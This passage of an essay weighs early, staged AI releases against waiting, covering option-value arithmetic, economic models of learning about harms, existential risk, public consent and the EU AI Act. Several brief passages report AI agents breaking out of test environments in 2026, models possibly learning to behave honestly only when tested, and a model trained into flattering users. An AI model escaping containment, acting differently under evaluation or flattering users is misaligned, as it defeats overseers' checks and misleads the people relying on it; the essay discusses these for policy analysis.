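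The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, points out that waiting has quasi-option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. A government that postpones cutting emissions until climate science improves avoids spending money it can't recover, but it lets the planet keep warming.

Arrow and Fisher's theory allows for some irreversible steps. Defending it against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stressed that irreversibility only lowers the expected benefit of going ahead, which may still exceed the cost.

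### A product that may be harmful

Suppose a developer could sell a product for two periods, and it brings people benefits worth 10 in each. There is a one-in-ten chance that the product also does them harm worth 60 a period. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is harmful, but one period of use will reveal any harm.

If the developer releases the product at once and withdraws it if it proves harmful, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−50) = 13. If it spends the first period on a perfect test and releases the product only if the test finds nothing, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, less the cost of the test. Immediate release is better even if the test is free, because people lose more from the delay than they gain from avoiding the harm.

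Now suppose that the harm persists after the developer withdraws the product, perhaps because people have copied it. A harmful product then costs a net 50 in the first period and 60 in the second, so immediate release is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−110) = 7. Testing is now better whenever it costs less than 2. (If withdrawal does nothing to stop the harm, the developer might as well leave the product on sale for its benefits. Release would then be worth 8, and the test would have to cost less than 1.)

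In this example, where a free test is available, a developer can reasonably release immediately if the chance of harm is at most 1 in 6 and withdrawal would stop the harm. If the harm would continue after withdrawal, that limit halves to 1 in 12.

Real tests miss some harmful products. If the test catches 80% of them, the developer will unknowingly release the rest in the second period, and testing is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 before subtracting its cost. If it catches only 60%, testing has no advantage over immediate release, even when the harm persists and the test is free. The two-period example also overstates the value of weak tests because it ends before a missed harm has had time to persist.

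A developer can also release the product to a tenth of the users first, then to everyone in the second period if nothing goes wrong. The table shows the expected value of each policy, assuming tests are free.

| What the developer does | Harm stops on withdrawal | Harm persists |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to everyone at once | 13 | 7 |
| Runs a perfect test first | 9 | 9 |
| Runs a test that catches 80% of harmful products | 8 | 8 |
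| Runs a pilot that always reveals the harm | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Runs a pilot that reveals the harm one time in ten | 4.9 | 4.8 |

A small pilot is about as good as a perfect free test if it reliably reveals the harm, but it is the worst choice if it rarely does, because people give up most of the first period's benefits and the developer learns almost nothing. Pilots therefore suit fairly common faults much better than changes that happen only when most people have the product.

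A pilot also has to be able to change the developer's decision. If the developer will expand access whatever the pilot shows, the pilot is only a slower release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which deals with companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from management research that taking a decision in steps doesn't automatically create an option. The company also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make when the time comes.

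### Does knowledge come from use or from time?

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about whether learning is a reason to adopt it faster or slower. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society does best to adopt slowly and begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest.

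In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

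These figures illustrate the theory and are not a forecast. Adoption is slow partly because the two technologies are assumed to start out equally good, so a sector gains nothing at first by switching. At 2.6%, the new technology is only about 13% better after 20 years. A large initial advantage would justify earlier adoption.

The most important assumption here is that news of a disaster arrives at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society something or add to the risk.

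Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nobody learns anything unless somebody uses it. Use therefore has the extra benefit of informing the next decision.

With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 60, as in the example above, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm was below 1 in 6, or about 17%. A planner who can learn from use and then withdraw should adopt it at any chance below about 29%, accepting an expected loss in the first period for the prospect of safe use in the second. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints a formula that would put the limit at 40%, but 29% follows from the payoffs it assumes.)

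Gans compares the two assumptions. In his table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if they can reverse it | Effect if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory, or simply with time | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

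When people can reverse adoption, learning by use speeds it up only among pessimists, because optimists would adopt the technology everywhere anyway. When they can't, learning by use moves both groups towards partial adoption. The same payoffs imply that an optimist should cut first-period adoption from 100% to 90% at a 10% chance of harm, and that a pessimist should raise it from zero to about 46% at an 18% chance.

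In both models, therefore, an optimist should hold back when adoption is irreversible. The models differ mainly in whether society has to use a technology to discover its harms. Fisher and Hanemann disagreed with their critic over the same question about developing land. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, which is a reason to allow some drilling. But biologists can study what an area's plants are worth without anyone developing the area, so ignorance about environmental damage is usually a reason to pay for research. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development the information requires, since a single exploratory well may be enough.

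For AI, the better assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps people make a known poison, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is better for that risk, provided that somebody runs them. Gans's assumption suits the question of which frauds will become popular. He also gives schools as a case where laboratory tests would show only the direct effects. AI may discourage pupils by making assessment harder, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn.

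In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an essay for a wider audience, Gans recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the version of his model in which adoption is reversible. In that version, the planner should adopt everywhere or nowhere, because a small experiment is unlikely to reveal anything. Small experiments make sense when the first few users reveal most of what there is to know.

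Other economists have tried to avoid choosing between the assumptions. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for people learning both by using a technology and by waiting, and recommend a limit on its pace that regulators adjust as they learn. Such a limit works reasonably well however the company learns. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator decide whether a system can be released directly to the public or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it.

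Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. They published this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the break-in hadn't happened, a good outcome wouldn't show that the risk had been worth taking, as Clifford argued about the shipowner.

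### What waiting costs

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of how many people would die if regulators waited for driverless cars to become nearly perfect. The study covered 500 scenarios for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

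Waiting leads to many deaths in this study because human drivers are so dangerous. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and each year of delay keeps people driving when they could have had a safer car. Self-driving cars also improve faster when more of them are on the road, as they would if Gans is right about learning. Anyone who wants to delay a technology that would replace something deadly has to count the deaths that would occur during the delay. The same applies to an AI model that would diagnose illness better than patients' current care does.

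But the cars in the study are already safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale. Most AI models don't replace a single activity with a known death rate, so nobody can say whether a new one is 10% safer than what it replaces. Even for cars, Kalra pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator who followed her advice would need to measure that, which her earlier work had shown to be very hard.

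The length of the delay also matters. The regulators in this scenario wait 20 years, while the AI evaluators who asked for more time wanted 20 business days. Kalra also warned that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. She thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her husband co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

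### Releases that nobody can recall

A death in a car crash is permanent, but the manufacturer can still recall the cars before the same fault kills anyone else. Option value depends on this ability to prevent further harm. A developer gives it up by publishing a model's weights and can lose it if the weights are stolen or leaked, as Stability AI did. Anyone who relies on being able to switch off a hosted model therefore also relies on the company's security.

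Switching off a hosted model stops people from getting new answers from it but doesn't take back the answers they already have. A criminal who used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw, and someone who got instructions for making a poison can still follow them. Once the wrong person has this kind of information, a hosted release is hardly more reversible than a published one.

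Habits can also make a release hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them even after they are clearly harming learning. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since many schools have banned phones after years of allowing them. But a school can't control what pupils use at home, and it would have to persuade teachers who had rebuilt their lessons around chatbots.

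OpenAI met a similar difficulty with individual users. When it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. The company was technically able to withdraw the model, but its customers' attachment to it made that harder.

A regulator also needs an alternative to switch to. Gans points to nuclear power, where military priorities influenced the early choice of reactor designs and the industry became tied to ones that weren't necessarily the safest or most efficient. By the time people discover what is wrong with one kind of AI, companies may have neglected every alternative, so he wants governments to fund research into other designs before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, go further and argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should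 support radical efforts to keep governments' options open.

### When there is no second try

All the calculations so far assume that somebody will be there in the second period to use what was learned. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers dangers for which this isn't true. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity.

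People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them. Bostrom argues that they can't handle existential risks this way, because they would have no chance to learn from a mistake. Societies would have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before any disaster happened. He adds that people may find these risks hard to take seriously, since they have never seen such a disaster.

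The argument is sound as far as it goes, because an existential risk has no limit on its loss and so fails the test that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* sets for an option. It is less clear how much delay the argument justifies. Suppose a delay does 10 units of harm and a test is certain to find the danger. Even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster then makes the delay worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds 10 million units, and the loss of humanity's whole future would exceed almost any figure. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he seems. The essay also claims that humans can't build a weapon that would kill everyone, and can recover from any mistake in the normal course of science. If true, this would answer Bostrom, but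 he could fairly reply that it assumes what it needs to prove.

A better objection is that waiting helps only if some test or analysis would reveal the danger. Bostrom shows that trial and error can't deal with an existential disaster without showing that foresight can.

### Do small failures come first?

Defenders of gradual release can argue that weaker systems will fail first, in ways people survive, and that developers will fix the problem before a system is strong enough to do irreparable damage. Bostrom accepts a version of this argument for meteors, since small impacts help scientists estimate how often a large one will happen. But he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent.

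The behavior of large meteors is unusually easy to predict from that of small ones, because both obey the same physics and neither behaves differently when astronomers are watching. Some early AI failures predict later ones almost as well. For example, a developer that keeps training its models to win users' approval can expect stronger models to flatter users too.

Developers may know that a failure will recur and still be unable to prevent it. The break-ins of 2026 were the kind of warning that gradualists predict, serious but far short of catastrophe. OpenAI strengthened its test environments after the July break-in, but another model got out in September.

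The same kinds of failure can return in a later model at quite different rates. OpenAI's researchers learned from GPT-5.2 which failures to look for in GPT-5.4, but in more than half the categories they tracked, GPT-5.2's failure rate poorly predicted GPT-5.4's.

Early failures can also be a poor guide to later ones when something too small to matter in a weak system becomes decisive in a strong one. In the 1930s, American engineers were building suspension bridges with longer spans and thinner decks. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the previous century, but engineers had come to treat it as a steady sideways push, which was good enough for heavier designs. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, was so light and flexible that a wind of about 40 miles an hour set its deck twisting, and it collapsed that November. The success of heavier bridges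 had made engineers confident in a method that left out the main danger to a light bridge.

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose testers catch a weak model lying and train it not to, and its successor never lies in a test. The successor may have become honest, or it may have become better at telling when someone is checking. The test results would be the same in either case, but the model's behaviour afterwards would be very different. A falling number of failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model that can recognise a test than for one that can't.

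Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose safety research on today's systems also protects people from later ones. Running a system creates some danger every month. Moving to a stronger system creates a further danger, which in Gan's model is the same however slowly the company moves. Gradual release helps with that further danger only if the company uses the time to learn things that will still be true of the next system.

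In one of Gan's scenarios, a company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, which cuts the danger from any later model to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be. If half of what the company learned turned out not to apply to later models, the danger would fall only to about three-eighths. Gan assumes that the knowledge carries over and doesn't measure whether it does. He takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, including a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

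His scenario also leaves very little time to react. At full speed, development takes 18 months from an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, and the second half of that progress happens in the last three months. OpenAI took nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch to add mental health emergencies to its standard tests. At that pace, a company would respond too late even if the lesson applied perfectly to the next model.

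Seeing few small failures may be less reassuring than it seems. By Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance of one from 20% to about 8%. This is reasonable only if the systems in use during those years could have caused the disaster. If only a much stronger system could cause it, the years without a disaster are no evidence of safety, and the chance is still 20%.

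A developer could check how long the lessons from its earlier models remain useful. Before updating its safeguards for a new model, it could test that model with the old safeguards in a sealed environment, then publish which earlier failures came back and which new failures the old tests missed. Results from several generations of models would show how quickly the lessons go out of date, although they couldn't reveal a danger that first appears in a later generation.

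## Whether the public has consented

Even if a developer could show that releasing a model early was the best policy on average, counting all the benefits of learning and all the harms of delay, someone harmed by the model could still object that nobody had asked them. Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong a person. For example, a surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not commit assault. If the public had agreed to the release of AI models in a similar way, Chaudhry's charge of experimenting on it would be much weaker.

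ChatGPT's users chose to use it, but bystanders, who are exposed to a system's risks without using it or agreeing to anything, made no such choice. The women whose photographs Grok edited were bystanders, and so is anyone who receives a scam message that a stranger wrote with an AI model.

### Clicking "I agree"

Most users accept terms of service when they sign up, and a court may well hold them to those terms, but their acceptance doesn't show that they knew what they were agreeing to. The communication scholars Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that take at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring members to hand over their first-born child as payment.

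Facebook relied on this kind of consent for an experiment on emotions. For one week in January 2012, it hid some happier or sadder posts from people's news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. The experiment involved 689,003 users. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. When the researchers published the results in 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. But the policy did not mention research until Facebook added the word four months after the experiment.

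A user's agreement still matters. Someone who knows that a chatbot can give false answers, and asks it for a recipe anyway, has accepted the risk of a bad recipe. But people can accept only the risks they know about, and the developer of a hosted model can change it after they have agreed. In April 2025, without asking its users first, OpenAI replaced the model they had signed up for with a much more flattering one.

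Better consent is possible when someone asks for it. Contributors to WildChat, for example, knew before they started typing that researchers would publish what they wrote.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She had not agreed to take part in the test. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that Uber had not designed its software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had at least taken a job that involved testing the car. To avoid the test, Herzberg would have had to know about it and stay off the roads.

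Uber had the state's permission. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed its cars in December 2016 after California insisted on a testing permit. He suspended the tests eight days after Herzberg's death. An elected representative had therefore agreed on behalf of everyone who used Arizona's roads. This consent was weak because the state had asked for so little in exchange. The investigators listed the state's poor oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

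### Would people have agreed?

A developer might argue that people would have agreed if asked, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, since almost anyone would want them to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. The fact that people would have agreed to a policy may show that it is fair to them, but it doesn't show that they accepted it.

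We can still test whether a release is fair by imagining people who don't know whether they will be users or victims of the product. They would probably accept careful road tests of a car that could save thousands of lives, but they would be very unlikely to accept a tool that lets strangers make nude images of them from photographs. For a general chatbot, their answer would depend on how many people it helps and how badly it hurts the others, and nobody has those figures when the developer has to decide whether to release it.

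The comparison with the unconscious patient is also weaker than it looks, because the doctor can't ask the patient or wait, while a developer can always ask some of the people at risk and can usually wait a few weeks.

### The veto

Martin and Schinzinger wanted informed consent to govern new technology. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected that this would let any affected person veto a technology, however large the benefits to everyone else. Van de Poel agrees, and says medicine mostly avoids this problem because a patient who refuses a trial drug changes only their own treatment. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant, however, can't refuse the risk of an explosion without closing the plant for everybody.

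Martin and Schinzinger had anticipated part of this difficulty. Where nobody can identify the individuals at risk, they proposed that the experimenters publish a clear account of what a rational person would need to know, and that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure consent on behalf of those at risk. Van de Poel points out that they left unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again let one person veto the experiment, and he doubts that agreement by a majority is still informed consent.

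His other objection is that the information may not exist. The risks of an experimental technology can be unknown as well as uncertain, whereas doctors running a trial usually know at least what kinds of harm to expect. This seems to me the weaker objection, since medicine has surprises too.

In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. People can consent to an unknown risk if the experimenter admits that it is unknown, and an AI developer could make the same admission.

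The veto objection is sound for AI's collective risks, such as a model helping someone release a pathogen, because nobody can opt out of them. Other risks, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot, fall mainly on the user. One person can refuse those risks without stopping anyone else from using the chatbot, so a developer can't cite the veto as a reason not to ask for users' consent.

In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that companies should first test AI products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting, as drug companies do. This more modest demand avoids much of the problem, because anyone who refused would stay out of the trial but could not veto the product. Such trials would work well for risks to users but would do little for people whom a volunteer might use the product to defraud.

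### Approval, information and a way out

Van de Poel proposes democratic approval, information, influence and a way to withdraw as substitutes for individual consent. Public bodies have rarely decided whether a company may release a particular chatbot. Italy came close in 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after it told people more about how it used their data and gave them a way to object. The authority was enforcing privacy law and did not judge whether the model was safe, but it showed that a public body can set conditions on a release. It could act only for people in Italy, while OpenAI's users live all over the world.

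OpenAI has also consulted the public. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. This is a form of influence over how the models behave, but the company still decided whether to release them.

Giving people a way to withdraw is difficult. Linnet Taylor, a data governance scholar based in the Netherlands, writes in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that companies are already building generative AI into the basic layers of applications that people can hardly avoid. An employee can close a ChatGPT account but may be unable to refuse the model inside their employer's software. Taylor also describes experimental homes where families live rent-free in exchange for being studied. They may be free to leave, but they would lose their home if they did.

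Bystanders have even less chance to withdraw. In *Prototype Ethics*, a thesis on testing technology in everyday settings, Mollen (2025) concludes that researchers often can't honour informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. One reason is that they can't easily identify the people involved in a test in an open, public environment. This is also a problem for van de Poel's substitutes for consent, because people who don't know they are part of an experiment can't influence it or leave it. Whether an experiment is acceptable for bystanders therefore depends mostly on public approval and on the other conditions that limit harm or compensate for it.

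### The A/B illusion

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), the American bioethicist Michelle Meyer gives the strongest defence of experimenting on people without asking them. She imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if they knew how much colleagues their own age were saving. Employees would accept it if the executive added this information to the company's annual letter on a hunch, or if she left it out. But if the executive sends each version to half the staff and compares the results, employees may be outraged that she experimented on them.

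Yet every employee gets a letter that the executive could properly have sent to everyone. Nobody consents in any of the three cases, whether she sends everyone the first letter, sends everyone the second, or tests both. The only difference is that she learns from the test which letter works. Asking for consent would spoil the comparison, because employees who knew about the two letters would behave differently. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for condemning such a test while accepting either untested policy.

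*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants in total, of how common this habit is. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections. The average rating was 3.93 for printing safety precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 for displaying them on posters, but only 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which worked better.

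None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four studies where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had informed or asked the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Health professionals reacted much like the public.

The business-school researchers Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn had reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition* (2019). In their six studies of corporate experiments, people found an experiment at least as acceptable as the worst policy it tested, even when it involved deception and lacked consent.

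Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, also think that Meyer and colleagues made the wrong comparison. They give the example of a dessert with dairy and a dessert with peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests. Handing out the two at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them object to experiments.

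The table applies this reasoning to four of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios. If people objected to an experiment only because they disliked a policy it tested, objections to the experiment could not exceed the objections to the two policies combined.

| Scenario | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Sum | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
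| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |

Dislike of the policies could therefore account for nearly all the objections in these four scenarios, if few people dislike both. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average, compared with 3.44 for whichever policy each person liked less. They had to estimate how strongly a person's ratings of the two policies correlate, because each original participant had rated only one option. They left out the other two scenarios because they considered them badly designed. In the hospital example, only the experiment showed a director who knew of two life-saving measures and gave each patient just one.

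Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, settled part of the dispute by having 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average for the policy each person liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. The exception was driverless cars, where the experiment averaged 3.62, compared with 3.31 for the less-liked policy, and 42% of people ranked the experiment best.

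In 2023, Nina Mazar and two colleagues reproduced the effect when they repeated one of the original studies, but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the altered versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. Some people do seem to show the effect in some situations, but the first studies probably exaggerated it. Meyer's moral argument doesn't depend on how people react, because it concerns what a company is morally allowed to do.

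### When the alternative is to wait

If a developer is going to release an update anyway, her argument gives good support for choosing at random who gets it first and measuring the effects. This does users no additional wrong, and they are better off than if the developer had given everyone the update and measured nothing.

Critics of learning by deployment want to hold the model back instead. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. Giving it to 800 million people harms 80,000 of them, and trying it on 1% harms 800. Withholding it harms none, though people lose whatever good it would have done. Meyer's argument shows that the small trial is better than the full release, but it doesn't compare the trial with withholding the update.

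Meyer recognises this, and writes that the right course is sometimes to stop a practice altogether, or to test it on small groups before launch as drug companies do. She thinks makers of digital products have more reason to learn about the effects in advance, because their products are usually quick and cheap to test. She adds that somebody always has to go first, and that small trials miss effects that are subtle or slow to appear.

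Her defence covers low-risk experiments on people who stand to benefit from the results, such as a company's continuing customers. She explicitly excludes passers-by. She also favours reviewing experiments independently beforehand and telling people afterwards. An update to a chatbot's tone might meet these conditions, but Uber's road test did not, because it was dangerous and Herzberg was a passer-by.

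The argument also assumes that the company could properly have imposed either policy on everyone. If it had no right to expose the public to an untested model, it also had no right to expose half the public, even if it kept good records.

### Rules that follow the funding

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on human research, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A review board must approve the research before it starts, and researchers normally need informed consent, though a board can waive consent for some low-risk studies. The board must include at least one person who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. Maryland extended the federal rules to all research on people in 2002, but most private companies elsewhere can test a chatbot on millions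 of users without review by such a board.

The Facebook experiment fell into this gap. Facebook altered the feeds, and researchers at Cornell University worked on the results. Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because the researchers were using existing data. Meyer defends the experiment's aim because earlier studies disagreed about whether the news feed harmed people, and only Facebook could find out. But she thinks the researchers should have sought review and told the users afterwards.

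A study by researchers at the University of Zurich caused even more public anger. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Some comments drew on personal details that a model had guessed from users' earlier posts, and in one instruction the researchers falsely told the model that those users had consented. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform people as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators revealed the study in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish.

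In the same week, OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flattering, after testing it on some users. People complained far more about the flattery than about having been test subjects.

Some of the difference in reaction is reasonable. The Reddit users thought they were arguing with people, while ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine. The Zurich researchers could also have learned without posting on the forum, as OpenAI had when it tested how persuasive its models were by showing evaluators their replies to posts from the same forum. But deception and necessity don't determine whether the Common Rule applies, since a company can deceive people or run a needless test without being subject to it.

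In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) finds no difference between regulated and unregulated research that would justify regulating only one of them. Unregulated research can also be dangerous, as Herzberg's death showed. Both kinds can take place in public and serve profit, curiosity or the common good. He is less certain about professional duties, because society might expect more of a university scientist than of a company engineer. But if such duties bind only the professions that have accepted them, the professions most willing to accept duties face the heaviest demands.

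Mollen also warns that partners in a joint project can exploit the gap. A company can collect data that a university's board would not let its researchers collect, and then give it to them. He doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of planning this, but he thinks others could.

His argument exposes the inconsistency better than it shows how to end it. As he acknowledges, governments could also treat the two alike by freeing universities from review. He also admits there is little evidence that ethics rules prevent harm, and in the Zurich case researchers ignored a committee's good advice. Still, the argument applies especially to iterative deployment, because a company that says it releases models to learn from them can't deny doing research as easily as one that only sells a product.

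Companies could close part of the gap by telling people more. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of social media users in his research chose transparency as the most important factor in platform experiments, making it the most common choice. He wants citizen juries and advisory boards to help shape the experiments because he doesn't expect self-regulation to work.

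### Consent in the EU's AI Act

The European Union requires consent for some tests, regardless of who funds them. Article 60 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. These include systems for hiring, marking exams, assessing credit and policing. The company needs an approved plan, but it may usually go ahead if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once for another six, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

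Under Article 61, participants must freely agree to a test after receiving clear information about its purpose, its length and their rights. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

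These are real protections, but they end when the test does. A company might need documented consent from 50 job applicants to try out a hiring tool for a month, but no consent to offer a general chatbot across Europe. Drug law requires consent during trials and evidence before sale. The Act treats the hiring tool similarly, because it also sets safety requirements for high-risk systems on the market. The consent rule and those requirements usually don't apply to a general chatbot, although the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

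These articles largely omit bystanders. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, a definition that does not fit a pedestrian well. Driverless cars fall mainly under separate vehicle law in any case.

The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery and left Article 61 unchanged. More companies could then run tests of this kind and would need their participants' consent, but the proposal gave no similar right to people who encounter a system after its release.

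## Who pays for the learning, and what law changes

Less than two weeks after Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber settled with her husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum. She had never consented to the road test, and the settlement could not change that, but it made the company that ran the test pay for some of the harm to her family. Companies that expect to pay for such harm also have a reason to prevent it.

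Economists call a cost an externality if it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Release shifts the cost of research to the public when the developer saves money on testing, outsiders suffer harm from flaws that tests would have found, and the developer doesn't share what it learns. OpenAI's release of an update that made its model flatter users met the first two conditions but not the third, because the company published a detailed account that any rival could use.

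### A fifth of the harm

If the product has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm worth 60 a period, and the harm continues after the developer withdraws it, society can expect 7 from immediate release and 9 from running a free, perfect test first. The developer's incentives are different if it collects all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the harm. It would gain 10 from a harmful product in the first period and bear 24 of harm, a fifth of the two-period total of 120, for a net loss of 14. Releasing at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−14) = 16.6 to the developer, and testing first is worth only 9.

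If the developer bears a share *s* of the harm, it gets 19 − 12*s* from immediate release. It will choose the test only if *s* is more than five-sixths, even though the test is free. A developer that bears a small share may also keep selling a product it knows is harmful. If withdrawing the product would end the harm, another period of sales earns the developer 10 and costs it 60*s*, so it gains by continuing if *s* is less than one-sixth.

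But few companies collect all the benefits of what they make. If the developer collects a share *b* of them, it prefers the test whenever 12*s* is greater than 10*b*. A developer that collects half the benefits and bears half the harm will make the same choice as society, and one that bears a fifth of the harm will choose the test if it collects less than 24% of the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI developers keep as little, they could be too cautious about releasing useful products even when they bear only a small part of the harm.

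This is the best reply to the charge that the public subsidises AI companies' research, but it is stronger for some products than for others because Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy. A general chatbot may well be worth far more to its users than they pay for it. Grok's image editing did not benefit the women in the photographs, and it is hard to think of a large benefit to anyone else that xAI wasn't paid for.

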